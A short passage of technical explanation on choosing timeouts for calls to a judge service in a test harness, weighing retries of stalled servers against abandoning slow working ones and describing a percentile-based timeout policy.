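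The tests should include a slow judge that still answers within its limit, because a harness that timed out on every call would pass all the other tests. No timeout can perfectly separate slow calls from hung ones. Klymenko's 3-second limit was short enough to retry a server that stalled for 5 seconds, but it also made every client abandon a working server that took 8.5 seconds to send its first words. Amazon decides what share of good calls it is willing to lose, such as 1 in 1,000, and sets the timeout at the response time that only that share exceeds. For a judge, the developer should measure response times on the longest submissions, since those calls are the most likely to time out.
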